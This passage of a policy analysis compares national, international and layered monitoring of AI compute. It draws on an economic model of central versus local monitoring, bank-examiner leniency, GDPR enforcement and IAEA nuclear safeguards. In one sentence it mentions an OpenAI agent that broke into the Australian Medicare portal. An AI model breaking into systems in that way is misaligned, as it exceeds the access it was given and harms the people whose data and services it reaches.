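These budgets support part of the case for local monitoring. National officials can probably do each visit, records request or prosecution more cheaply than an international body can. But every national system also needs specialists, software and test methods before the first visit. Ten institutes with the British institute's budget would together cost £660 million a year, and much of their research on methods would overlap.

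Duplication would matter less if only the United States and China did the monitoring, since their two systems could cover most of the world's AI compute and duplicate costs only once. Duplicated costs are worst among the many countries that each have a small share of the compute.

Whether national monitoring costs less also depends on how small a cluster the monitor has to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the relevant threshold falls, because more actors could then break the rules. They also expect hidden sites to become much harder to find, since a small one looks like any other building. Each registry or laboratory would have more local work to do and satellites would help less, so the cost advantage would probably shift towards national regulators.

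Distrust makes national monitoring more expensive. If a rival doesn't believe a domestic inspection, it will pay for its own intelligence or insist on a second inspection. A fairer comparison would count the cost of convincing everyone who needs to know the result. That may be only the local regulator if the question is whether a company complied with domestic law, but for an agreement between the United States and China it includes the other government.

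This affects equipment most. If the 24 countries with enough public compute for training each designed their own meter, every country would want to examine the other 23 designs for hidden flaws, which would take 552 examinations. A common design would need 24, one by each country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that several countries would have to audit such hardware and software together before anyone could be confident that they contained no secret "backdoors". National officials could still install and read the meters.

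## When coordination is worth the higher cost

Some monitoring tasks cost more when an international body does them, and the extra spending is worthwhile only if countries then achieve something they would not have achieved separately. *Too Big to Monitor?* (Tchuente, 2025) models this choice for public services, using data on US nursing homes. The paper does not cover AI, but the trade-off is the same. Local monitoring is cheaper, while central monitoring can take advantage of how the monitored parties influence each other.

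### How the model works

The model has n identical providers, which are nursing homes in the paper and could be countries for compute. Each provider chooses its effort, e, or how much care it takes. A regulator chooses m, how intensively to monitor them all. The effectiveness of monitoring, f, is how much one more unit of monitoring adds to a provider's reward for effort. Interdependence, L, is how much a provider raises its own effort when the average effort of the others rises by one unit, and it ranges from 0 to just under 1.

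A provider's payoff is

(1 + Lē + mf)e − e²/2

where ē is the average effort of the others. The last term is the cost of effort, which rises more and more steeply. The provider does best with an effort of 1 + Lē + mf. Since the providers are identical, they all choose the same effort, and solving for it gives

e = (1 + mf)/(1 − L)

Dividing by 1 − L accounts for the feedback between providers. At L = 0.25, an incentive that would raise an isolated provider's effort by 3 raises each provider's effort by 4, because each also responds to the others.

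Monitoring costs Km²/2. The regulator maximises total effort minus this cost, which leads it to choose m = nf/(K(1 − L)). Tchuente assumes that under local monitoring L is zero and the cost parameter is K_D. Welfare is then

n + n²f²/(2K_D)

Central monitoring has a higher cost parameter, K_C, but makes use of interdependence, so welfare is

n/(1 − L) + n²f²/(2K_C(1 − L)²)

In the model, only the central regulator benefits from providers' influence on each other. If that influence were just as strong under local monitoring, the cheaper system would always be the better choice, as the more general version of the model in the paper confirms. L is therefore best read as the extra mutual influence that coordination creates.

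This makes L different from the spillover k in the two-country example, which measured how much one country cares about monitoring in the other. An American inspection might prevent a serious attack on Australia without giving Australian officials any reason to inspect their own data centres more carefully. In that case k would be large and L would be zero.

### The break-even point

With no interdependence, local monitoring wins because it costs less. As L approaches 1, welfare under central monitoring grows without limit. It rises steadily in between, so there is exactly one break-even level, L*, above which central monitoring is better. If x stands for 1/(1 − L), the two systems are equal when

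x + nf²x²/(2K_C) = 1 + nf²/(2K_D)

This is a quadratic equation in x, and L* is 1 − 1/x. The table gives L* for f = 1 and K_D = 1.

| Cost of central monitoring relative to local (K_C/K_D) | 2 providers | 10 providers | Very many providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In a very large group, L* approaches 1 − √(K_D/K_C). Feedback of that strength multiplies effort by the square root of the cost ratio, √(K_C/K_D). If central monitoring costs twice as much, coordination has to raise each provider's effort by about 41% for a given amount of monitoring. If it costs four times as much, coordination has to double effort.

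### Whether larger groups need central monitoring

The paper's best-known claim, which is in its title, is that a large enough network becomes too big for local monitoring. Tchuente bases this on part of a theorem, which states that L* falls as n grows. But L* rises with n in every row of the table, and the paper's formulas imply that it always does.

The error is in the proof, which treats local welfare as growing only in proportion to n. The paper's own formula for local welfare also contains a quadratic term, n²f²/(2K_D). At the break-even point, central monitoring has the larger linear term, so local monitoring must have the larger quadratic term. Doubling n doubles the linear terms but quadruples the quadratic ones, so local monitoring then gives higher welfare. This holds for any f and any costs, as long as K_C is greater than K_D.

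With L = 0.25, f = 1, K_D = 1 and K_C = 2, the totals are easy to check by hand:

| Providers | Welfare with local monitoring | Welfare with central monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 84 | 80 |

Central monitoring is better with fewer than six providers and local monitoring is better with more than six, the opposite of the paper's claim. The appendix version of the model, in which local monitoring also has some interdependence, has the same problem. With fixed cost parameters, adding providers can shift the choice from central to local monitoring but never the reverse.

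No corrected version seems to have appeared. The IDEAS index of economics papers still listed the original as a working paper in June 2026. A follow-up, *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (Tchuente, 2026), repeats in words the prediction that monitoring breaks down beyond a certain scale.

There is still a break-even point, and it still rises with the relative cost of central monitoring. The effect of group size depends on how costs grow. In the model, a single level of monitoring covers all n providers and costs the same whether there are two of them or two hundred, which is an unusual assumption. It could be realistic for a test method, which everyone can use once somebody has developed it, but it is unrealistic for site visits.

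Suppose instead that each country pays for its own regulator, which serves only that country, while a central body can still cover every country from one budget. Local welfare is then n + nf²/(2K_D), which grows in proportion to n, and L* falls as the group grows, consistent with the theorem. If the central body also has to pay separately for each country, n cancels out and L* doesn't depend on group size. The next table shows L* in all three cases when central monitoring costs ten times as much as local monitoring.

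| How costs grow | 2 countries | 5 countries | 10 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One budget covers everyone under both systems (the paper's formulas) | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Separate national budgets, one central budget | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Separate cost for each country under both systems | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The second row probably comes closest to a chip registry, which many countries would otherwise build for themselves. With more than ten countries, a central registry would be the better option even without interdependence, because the members share its cost. The third row is closer to site inspections. So large groups may well need central monitoring for some tasks, but to avoid duplicated costs rather than because of the feedback that the paper emphasises.

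### The evidence from nursing homes

Tchuente tests the model on about 12,600 US nursing homes. The federal agency that oversees them, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, places a few persistently bad ones under closer supervision as "Special Focus Facilities". Tchuente looks for a size at which the number of these facilities in a county, or in a chain under common ownership, starts to rise faster, and reports breaks near seven homes per county and 34 per chain.

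The county figure is less certain than it sounds. The paper gives the break as 2.20 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to nine homes, but elsewhere it gives values corresponding to six or seven.

A more serious problem is that the outcome is a count of failing homes, and the paper plots it against the logarithm of the total number of homes. Suppose every home had the same 2% chance of failing. Counties with 10, 20 and 40 homes would then have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 failures on average. Each doubling is an equal step on a logarithmic scale, but the second step adds twice as many failures as the first. A line with one bend would fit this curve better than a straight line, even though every home was equally likely to fail. The paper's placebo tests don't rule this out, because they replace either the failure count or the total number of homes with something else, such as the share of homes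 that are non-profit.

Homes also resemble their neighbours more in large counties. If the average rating of the other homes in the county is one star higher, a home's own rating tends to be 0.15 stars higher in small counties and 0.76 stars higher in large ones. This difference could arise without stronger mutual influence in large counties, because an average over many neighbours is a more reliable guide to local conditions than an average over a few. If the correlation between any two homes in the same county were 0.1, whatever the county's size, the same calculation would give about 0.25 with three neighbours and 0.69 with twenty.

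The other results are mixed. The number of deficiencies inspectors found varied about twice as much in large counties as in small ones. Between inspections, homes in large counties also got worse by about 0.6 deficiencies relative to homes in small counties. But contrary to the model's prediction, large chains were more uniform than small ones. The evidence that homes in large chains got worse was too imprecise to be conclusive.

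Even if all the patterns were real, they wouldn't show which level of government should do the monitoring. The same federal agency oversees every home in the data, and no county switched from a local regulator to a central one, so we can't compare the two. The patterns are also correlations, as Tchuente says of the neighbour effects, and large counties may differ from small ones in their patients, wages or supply of nurses.

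The follow-up study of food inspections fixes one of these problems by using a rate. Tchuente calculated the share of US Food and Drug Administration inspections between 2009 and 2019 that ended in the most serious finding, which averaged 4%. In counties with more than about 71 food businesses, this share was higher and rose faster as the number of businesses grew, while inspections per business levelled off or fell. This is better evidence that inspectors can become overstretched. It could also mean that busy inspectors go to the worst businesses first, though Tchuente found limited support for that. Tchuente acknowledges that these results, too, are not causal, and an overstretched inspectorate might just need more inspectors.

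Size can also help a monitor. *Clustering, Agency Costs and Operating Efficiency* finds that nursing homes located near others in the same chain had higher quality, after allowing for staffing and the types of patients. It suggests that managers can monitor homes more efficiently when the homes are close together. AI data centres are also clustered, so a monitor may not need to visit many places to cover a large amount of compute.

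An experiment in Paraguay comes closer to testing which level of government should decide. *Government Decentralization Under Changing State Capacity* examines who should choose which agricultural extension agents, the officials who advise farmers, are monitored with a new technology. Local supervisors knew enough to pick agents who would respond more to monitoring. The value of this knowledge depended on how sophisticated the central decision-maker was and on what share of the agents would be monitored.

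The second condition applies because knowing whom to monitor has no value if everyone will be monitored. Similarly, local knowledge wouldn't help inspectors choose which large data centres to visit if they visited all of them, but it would matter more if they could visit only one in twenty. However, the experiment took place within one government, whose supervisors had no foreign rival to worry about.

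### What the parameters mean for compute

The model can be applied to compute by treating each country as a provider. The table shows what each parameter would mean and how much is known about it.

| Parameter | Meaning for compute | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| n | Countries with enough chips to matter | Roughly: 24 have public compute suitable for training |
| e | How carefully a country registers chips, checks workloads and acts on breaches | No agreed scale |
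| m | How intensively outsiders or regulators check this work | A policy choice |
| f | How much more careful a country becomes because of the checks | Not measured |
| L | How much more careful it becomes because others are more careful | Not measured |
| K_D and K_C | Cost of the same checks when done nationally or centrally | Only rough comparisons with other agencies |

L is probably positive, for three reasons. Malaysia's customs records are more useful for finding smuggled chips if China's records are also accurate. A country that inspects strictly has less reason to fear losing data centres if its neighbours do too. A government may also be more willing to restrain its developers if it can see a rival doing the same.

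L could also be negative. If the United States catches most smugglers, other governments may spend less on looking for them. The model excludes this possibility, but such free-riding is common when everyone benefits from work that somebody else can do. A central body would then have to offset the free-riding before it achieved any net gain.

A study could try to estimate L from how other countries respond when one country tightens its rules for reasons unrelated to them. If they put more effort into their own checks, that would be evidence of a positive L. The researcher would have to exclude cases in which the first country pressed the others to follow, as the United States has done with export controls.

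The effect of monitoring is also hard to measure, partly because it can be short-lived. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that nursing homes respond strongly to a major inspection, but nearly all the responses disappear as soon as it is over. An annual visit to a data centre could have the same weakness if the operator knew the date. Permanent meters and random checks of stored records covering the whole year would presumably have a longer effect.

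Effectiveness might also differ between the two levels, although the model uses the same f for both. If central checks were more effective, central monitoring could be the better choice even without interdependence (L = 0). In that case, a central body that costs twice as much breaks even when its checks are about 41% more effective. This could happen if foreign inspectors found breaches that domestic officials overlooked. If they instead knew less about local companies, f would be lower at the central level and coordination would need larger benefits elsewhere to justify its cost.

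### When the central body is cheaper

The model assumes that K_C is greater than K_D, but the central body is probably cheaper for some monitoring tasks, in which case the model has no trade-off. If the two costs are equal, any positive L favours central monitoring. If the central body costs half as much, central monitoring is better in a large group even with some free-riding, as long as L is above about −0.41.

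Comparing K_C and K_D for each task is therefore more useful than settling on one figure for all monitoring. A shared registry or test laboratory costs less than separate national ones and probably involves some interdependence, so both considerations favour coordination. Both favour leaving prosecution to national bodies, because it is much cheaper to do nationally and there is little reason to think that a central prosecutor would make every member much more careful. Site inspections are the difficult case, because foreign inspectors cost more but may be the best way to convince one government that another is doing its share.

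### When the least monitored country matters most

In the model, protection depends on total effort, so one country's extra care can make up for another's neglect. That isn't true if a developer who wants to avoid monitoring can choose the country with the weakest checks. Suppose nine countries monitor at a level of 3 and a tenth at a level of 1. The average is 2.8, but the developer goes to the tenth country and faces a level of 1. Raising the tenth country to 2 would double the monitoring the developer faces, while raising the other nine to 4 would add nothing.

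In this case, each national regulator has little reason to do more than the weakest one, and a central body can be worth a high cost even if it improves monitoring in only one or two places. A common minimum also provides nearly all of the benefit, since national measures beyond it add little.

Coordination also helps more when more countries could host a dangerous training run. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of stopping such a run, and a determined developer can try them one after another. The chance that every country stops it is 90% with two countries, 60% with ten and 29% with 24. If a central body raised each country's chance to 99%, these figures would rise to 98%, 90% and 79%. The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because a failed attempt in one country would probably alert the others.

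The improvement grows from 8 percentage points with two countries to 49 with 24, which is close to the intuition behind "too big to monitor". But the gain per country falls from 3.9 points to 2.1. As the group grew, a central body would therefore become better value if its costs were mostly fixed, but worse value if it paid separately for each country.

Only countries with many thousands of chips can be the weakest link in controlling frontier training, but almost any country could be the weakest link in preventing someone from running a stolen model, because one server may be enough to run it.

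### When one country hosts most of the compute

In the model, all providers are the same size, but in reality the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. If the risk from a country is proportional to its compute, a US regulator that prevented half of the harm from American data centres would remove 36% of the world's risk. An international body that covered every country except those two could remove at most 18%, even with perfect monitoring.

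Unequal size also changes how interdependence works. In an appendix, Tchuente replaces the number of providers with an effective size that depends on who influences whom. For example, suppose L is 0.25 and other countries respond to the United States, but the United States responds to nobody. Without coordination, every country's effort is 1 before the effect of monitoring. With coordination, the others rise to 1.25 and the United States stays at 1. Compute-weighted effort rises by only 7%, compared with 33% if all countries were equal and influenced each other.

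A large group would then be willing to pay only about 14% more for central monitoring, instead of about 78%. If the United States responded to everyone else instead, effort would rise by 18% and the acceptable extra cost would be about 39%. So the value of a central body depends a good deal on whether it can change what the largest host does.

Concentration may also make coordination easier. If 24 countries wanted to check each other directly, they would need 276 separate arrangements, which is a good reason to set up a common body. A single arrangement between the United States and China would cover most of the compute, though other countries would still need a way to influence it.

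The country with the weakest checks and the country hosting the most chips can both matter, for different risks. Stricter checks in countries with few chips would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. A developer trying to hide a forbidden training run, however, would be more likely to look for a country where nobody checks, if it could get enough chips there.

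## Whether monitors have reason to do the job properly

The welfare comparisons so far have mostly assumed that a monitor does what it is told. But a national regulator might go easy on companies its government wants to succeed, and an international one might serve its most powerful members. There is better evidence about national regulators, mainly because economists have compared how two bank regulators rated the same banks.

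### The pull on national regulators

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. Suppose a government has spent years helping a domestic AI developer become a national champion. If the regulator finds that the developer has broken a rule, the country may lose investment, jobs and perhaps its lead over a rival. The government usually sets the regulator's budget and appoints its head, so the regulator's officials have good reason to accept the developer's explanation.

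A national monitor has even more reason to be lenient with the state's own projects. An inspector at a military cluster or state laboratory would be reporting on another part of the government that pays them. These are also the sites a rival government would most want checked.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who analyse AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, argue that companies can play countries off against each other and pull regulators away from the public interest. They say the French developer Mistral has partly done this in the EU and technology companies have done it in the United States. These examples are mostly about how governments write rules, so bank examinations offer better evidence on whether inspectors overlook breaches of existing rules.

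### State and federal examiners at the same banks

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studied state-chartered US banks. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting most of the healthy ones every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The schedule sets whose turn it is, so a bank in trouble can't pick the gentler examiner. Any regular difference in the ratings should therefore come from the examiners.

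Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in bank ratings but only 45% of the upgrades. They made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap appeared in every component of the rating but was largest for management quality, which probably depends most on the examiner's judgement. If compute is similar, national regulators would be more reliable at counting chips than at deciding whether an ambiguous workload broke a rule.

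The federal examiners don't seem to have simply been too harsh, since banks' lending grew just as fast under federal supervision, while they held more capital and reported more bad loans. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. A bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal examiners had previously rated it more harshly than state examiners had. That last result is partly circular, because a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that leniency caused the failures.

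State examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about 50%. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners, but the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Examiners did not seem to go easy on banks in the hope of a job later, since fewer of them moved into finance in the lenient states. In January 2012, Agarwal and colleagues had still attributed part of the leniency to capture by industry, so the cause of the leniency is less certain than the gap itself. Researchers still rely on the gap, and *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses it to study how strict supervision affected banks in the financial crisis.

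A compute regulator would probably face more pressure to be lenient than state bank examiners did. Most of these banks were small, with average assets of roughly $100 million to $160 million in 1996, and state examiners were more lenient with the larger ones. A frontier developer can matter to a whole country's economy. If the unemployment result also holds for compute, a national regulator would be most lenient when the economy depended most on AI investment.

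### Ireland and the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an example of one country's regulator acting for many. A company that handles personal data across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base, known as its lead authority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, among others. Ireland gets much of the tax revenue and many of the jobs from these companies, but it has only about 1% of the EU's population and therefore a tiny share of the people whose privacy is at risk.

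The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other countries' regulators can object. If they can't agree, a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After the board intervened, the fine was €225 million. In 2023 the Irish regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, and the board's decision led to a fine of €1.2 billion.

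Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, but give no figures. The claim seems too strong, since Ireland has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other country. The regulator's mild draft decisions could also reflect caution about losing an appeal. Still, in both cases, regulators without a large technology industry to protect wanted much tougher penalties on the same facts.

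The other regulators could correct a fine more easily than an investigation, because they relied on the evidence Ireland had collected. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the board could order the Irish regulator to investigate further. Later that year the EU adopted a reform of cross-border procedure, which will apply from April 2027. It normally gives investigations 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases, and requires the lead authority to tell the others about the main issues early. The reform keeps the lead authority, but the AI Act avoids the problem for general-purpose models by putting the Commission in charge of them.

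### A central supervisor that counts foreign losses

Two models of European bank supervision help explain when a central body improves on local ones. In *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union* (Colliard 2017), the local supervisor ignores losses that fall on foreign investors, while the central one counts all investors' losses.

A hypothetical example shows how this makes the local supervisor lenient. A bank has lent €100, half of it borrowed from foreigners. If the loans succeed, they return €110, of which the foreigners receive €52.50. If a supervisor closes the bank early, the loans fetch €80, of which the foreigners receive €40. If the bank fails, nobody gets anything. The central supervisor counts everyone's money, so it closes the bank if the chance of success is below 80/110, or 73%. The local supervisor counts only what is left after the foreigners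 are paid, which is €57.50 if the loans succeed and €40 if the bank closes early, so it waits until the chance is below 70%. If foreigners had provided 80% of the money on the same terms, the local supervisor would wait until the chance was below 62%.

A tougher supervisor also gives the bank more reason to hide its problems. Suppose the central supervisor would close 30% of banks if it could see their true condition, and the local one would close 20%. If banks hide their problems so that only 60% of central inspections reveal their condition, compared with 95% of local ones, the central supervisor closes 18% of banks and the local one 19%. Colliard finds that a mixture of central and local inspections can therefore be best, with more central ones when more of the losses would fall abroad. AI developers could also hide their activity, for instance by splitting a training run among several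 providers, so a stricter monitor could improve oversight less than its designers expect.

Central supervision also encourages foreigners to lend, and foreign lending makes central supervision more useful. A region can get stuck with too little of both, because a central supervisor who sees few foreign lenders concludes that she isn't needed. According to the 2020 version of *Optimal Supervisory Architecture*, a region can also get stuck with too much central supervision. Governments may similarly avoid foreign data centres because nobody they trust inspects them. If so, low cross-border use of compute would be a poor argument against an international monitor.

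### A central supervisor that needs local information

In Colliard's model, the central supervisor can inspect banks herself. In *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017) assume instead that she makes the decisions but relies on a local supervisor for information. The local supervisor honestly passes on whatever he finds, but he chooses how hard to look. He also loses more than she does when the authorities take over a bank, perhaps because his country loses a national champion.

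When a central supervisor decides what to do about banks, local supervisors' effort to monitor them changes in two ways. They have less reason to look for problems, because the central supervisor may use what they find against banks they would rather spare. But the central supervisor's tougher standard also leads some banks to give up on compliance and take bigger risks than even local supervisors would accept, which gives local supervisors a reason to look harder to catch those banks.

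The balance depends on how much the two supervisors disagree. In the paper's numerical example, a takeover costs the local supervisor 0.25, on a scale where the bank's total investment is 1. The table shows what happens as the cost to the central supervisor falls, which makes her tougher. The rows for 0.25 and 0.126 are from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Cost of a takeover to the central supervisor | Chance that the local supervisor discovers a bank's true position |
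|---|---|
| 0.25 (no disagreement) | 4.1% |
| 0.20 | 5.4% |
| 0.15 | 4.8% |
| 0.126 | 1.5% at best |
| 0.12 | 0% |

A moderate disagreement with the central supervisor makes the local supervisor more diligent, but a large one makes him stop inspecting. He may already stop at a disagreement of 0.126. If banks expect no inspections, so many of them meet his standard but not the central one that he prefers not to know. Carletti and colleagues show that when inspections stop, the central supervisor would do better to hand the decision back to him.

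The example shows the direction of the effects but not their likely size. The average chance that a bank's investments succeed is 66.9% under a local supervisor, 66.8% under a central supervisor with a cost of 0.126, and 66.7% with no supervision.

An international compute monitor that relied on national data could have the same problem. Suppose a developer's breach of an agreed limit would bring trade penalties on its home country. The national regulator might then accept a cloud provider's summary without asking for the logs, or stop comparing usage records with electricity readings. Its reports would be honest but nearly empty, and the international monitor might mistake the lack of findings for compliance. A government could also order its regulator to conceal what it knew, but the model excludes concealment.

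The monitor would therefore need some information that national regulators don't control, such as sales records from chip makers and satellite images. It might also get better data by starting with standards only slightly stricter than its members' own, since a small disagreement makes local monitors work harder. Carletti and colleagues point to two safeguards in the euro area. The European Central Bank can take over supervision of any bank, and its staff lead mixed-nationality inspection teams.

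### The incentives of an international body

An international monitor would be less tied to any one country's favored companies, but its members could still capture it. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, which has more than 15%, can block them alone. If a compute monitor used the same rule and allocated votes in proportion to compute, the United States would have a veto and China, with about 10%, would not. If each UN member had one vote instead, the 24 countries with enough public compute for training would hold only 12% of the votes. The countries with the most compute to inspect would be unlikely to accept that.

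Companies could lobby an international body too, and they would need to win over only that one body. Colliard mentions a model by Boyer and Ponce in which a central supervisor is more susceptible to lobbying than separate supervisors are. Lancieri and colleagues worry that countries might harmonise their AI rules around what companies want, causing serious harm to society.

International bodies can also be slow, especially when a finding has political consequences. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. In the three years before the board's finding, a developer could have completed 17 of the 16,000-chip training runs described earlier, at 65 days each. A compute monitor would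 need the authority to report a suspected breach without waiting for a vote.

International bodies are also less accountable than national ones. Most have immunity from national courts, so a company wrongly accused by one might have nowhere to appeal. The EU is an exception, because companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's own courts.

Inspectors may also pass secrets to their home governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN replaced that inspectorate the same year. Governments had lent many of the old inspectors to the UN, but the new ones were UN employees. Being employed by the UN gave them less reason to serve a government, though some still might have.

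### The danger of concentrating control over AI

A more basic objection is that a body with power over the world's compute could itself become dangerous. If it decided who may train frontier models, a government or group of officials that took it over would gain enormous influence over AI everywhere. Its mistakes would also affect every country. When one national regulator fails, people can compare it with others and developers can work elsewhere, but neither would be possible under a single world authority.

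This objection is much stronger against allocation than against monitoring. A body that only counts chips and checks reports can't stop anyone from training a model. But its full list of the world's AI data centres would still help anyone planning sabotage or theft. The danger would grow if the monitor also held the keys to a system for switching chips off remotely.

Control is already quite concentrated without an international body. A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the US government has shown that it can cut off access to a model worldwide. An international monitor might make it harder for one state to gain a dominant position in secret, but that wouldn't justify giving the monitor power to allocate compute.

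A narrow mandate is probably the best protection. The treaty could limit the body to keeping a chip registry and verifying large workloads, and leave penalties and allocation to the member states. Somebody who captured the body could hide or invent a breach, but could not shut down a data centre. But a narrow mandate can become outdated. A treaty that covered only training runs would have missed the growing importance of compute for running models, and members who benefited from the gap could block an amendment. Regular reviews would help, provided any new power still needed the members' consent.

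Publishing the monitor's methods would let governments and researchers look for errors and ask why it had treated two similar countries differently. Publication needn't help cheats much if the monitor chooses which records to check at random, because they still couldn't predict its choices. The results would be harder to publish because they could reveal commercial or military secrets.

Rotating the inspectors would give them less time to form loyalties to the companies they visit. But experienced bank examiners were less lenient, so moving people too often could lose more in knowledge than it gained in independence. Alternating between institutions also caused problems. Before the 1994 law, state and federal examiners generally both inspected a bank in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the examiners began to take turns, the banks got better ratings than similar banks whose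 supervision hadn't changed, while holding slightly less capital. Banks also began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal visit. Mixed teams that arrive unannounced would avoid both problems, as long as the host government allowed inspectors in at short notice.

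## National monitoring checked by an international body

In layered monitoring, an international body checks the work of national regulators. This is meant to keep costs low without requiring other countries to trust those regulators' unverified claims. States have monitored nuclear material this way for about half a century, and several designs for an international compute monitor are based partly on that system.

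### How the layers divide the work

The international body first sets a common standard for which chips count, which training runs developers must report and what records operators must keep. Each state writes the standard into its own law, registers its chips, inspects its data centres and sends its records to the international body. The body then visits some of the sites and repeats the checks. It also compares the state's records with independent data, such as satellite images. If it finds a problem, it tells its members, who decide what to do.

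The repeat visits are more likely to expose false national reports when there are more of them. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and the international body picks ten at random each year. If the national regulator has covered up breaches at five sites, inspectors have a 69% chance of visiting at least one of them. If it has covered up breaches at only one, the chance is 20%. Random visits are therefore much more likely to catch a regulator that is lenient with everybody than one that protects a single national champion. The body would probably want to make annual visits to the sites most capable of frontier training and pick at random among the rest.

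To illustrate the saving, suppose each of the 50 sites needs four visits a year, and a visit by foreign inspectors costs twice as much as one by national inspectors. National inspectors could do all 200 visits for 200 units of money, and foreign inspectors could do them for 400. If national inspectors did them all and foreign inspectors repeated a fifth of them, the total would be 280. That is 30% less than using foreign inspectors alone, but 40% more than using national inspectors alone.

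### How the IAEA uses national records

A non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has to keep accounts of its nuclear material. Plant operators record what enters and leaves, and about once a year they measure what they have. The accounts then give

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The state reports these figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the state's records, measure some of the material themselves and send samples to the agency's own laboratories. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, the agency must make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. It must also make independent measurements and reach its own conclusion, though good national accounts can reduce the work involved.

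The same calculation works for chips. If an operator starts the year with 20,000, buys 6,000, sells 1,000 and scraps 500, it should have 24,500. If inspectors find 24,100, the operator has to explain where the other 400 went. At the rate used earlier for H100s, those 400 would need about two years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

In 2024, the IAEA carried out 3,000 verifications at 1,300 sites, an average of just over two per site. Between visits, it relies partly on cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved the nuclear material. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they may have to measure everything again.

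Good records of a state's declared nuclear material don't show whether it has more elsewhere. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on what states declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The agency later gained wider access and began to consider information from national intelligence services. Trager and colleagues describe how it protected that information by limiting it to a few staff, who signed confidentiality agreements, and by punishing leaks. The agency could also still check for itself what governments told it. A compute monitor would need similar powers and safeguards, because even perfect records for declared data centres would not reveal a hidden one.

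### Euratom and ABACC

The EU has a regional layer of nuclear inspection between its member states and the IAEA. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 gave the European Commission its own nuclear inspectors, who can enter civil nuclear sites, examine records and question staff. The Commission can also punish operators directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months after the company broke the rules. The Commission's AI Office has much weaker powers over data centres.

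The Euratom countries without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1973, which left two sets of inspectors doing much of the same work. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to plan visits together, share equipment and laboratory work, and avoid sending two people to do one person's job. The IAEA still has to obtain enough evidence to reach its own conclusions. It is hard to say how much the partnership itself saved, because the IAEA was also making other changes to its methods, such as using more remote cameras and short-notice visits.

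In 1991, after years of running nuclear programmes outside full international inspection, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency called ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. It carries out around 100 inspections a year, so each government gets its evidence about the other from its own experts. The IAEA has also checked both countries since 1994 under a four-way agreement. It coordinates its visits with ABACC but draws its own conclusions.

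Having an international body check national monitoring doesn't remove disputes about secrecy. In 2004 Brazil used panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The two sides agreed to let inspectors check the flow of uranium without a full view of the centrifuges.

ABACC is probably a better model than Euratom for the United States and China, because neither country would need to hand authority to a common government. But Argentina and Brazil had become friendlier before they set up ABACC, and neither had a nuclear weapon to protect. Its success is therefore weak evidence that mutual inspection would work between rivals racing to build the same technology.

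### The loss of access in Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and by late November 2026 Iran had still not let the IAEA back into them. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

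The IAEA cannot verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. At 60% enrichment, the highly enriched uranium would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Iran also declared a plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

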